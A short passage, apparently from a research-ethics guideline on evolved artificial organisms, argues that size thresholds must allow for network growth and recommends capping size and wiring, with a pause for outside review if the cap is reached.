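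A threshold for evolved organisms also has to allow for change. A population may start with 20-unit networks and end with networks of thousands of units and loops that nobody planned. A researcher should therefore judge the project by the largest and most capable organism the software allows, or cap size and wiring so that every descendant stays below the threshold. The cap has no effect if the population would never have reached it. If the population does reach it, the researcher has to stop and decide whether to raise it, and that would be a good time to ask for the outside opinion.
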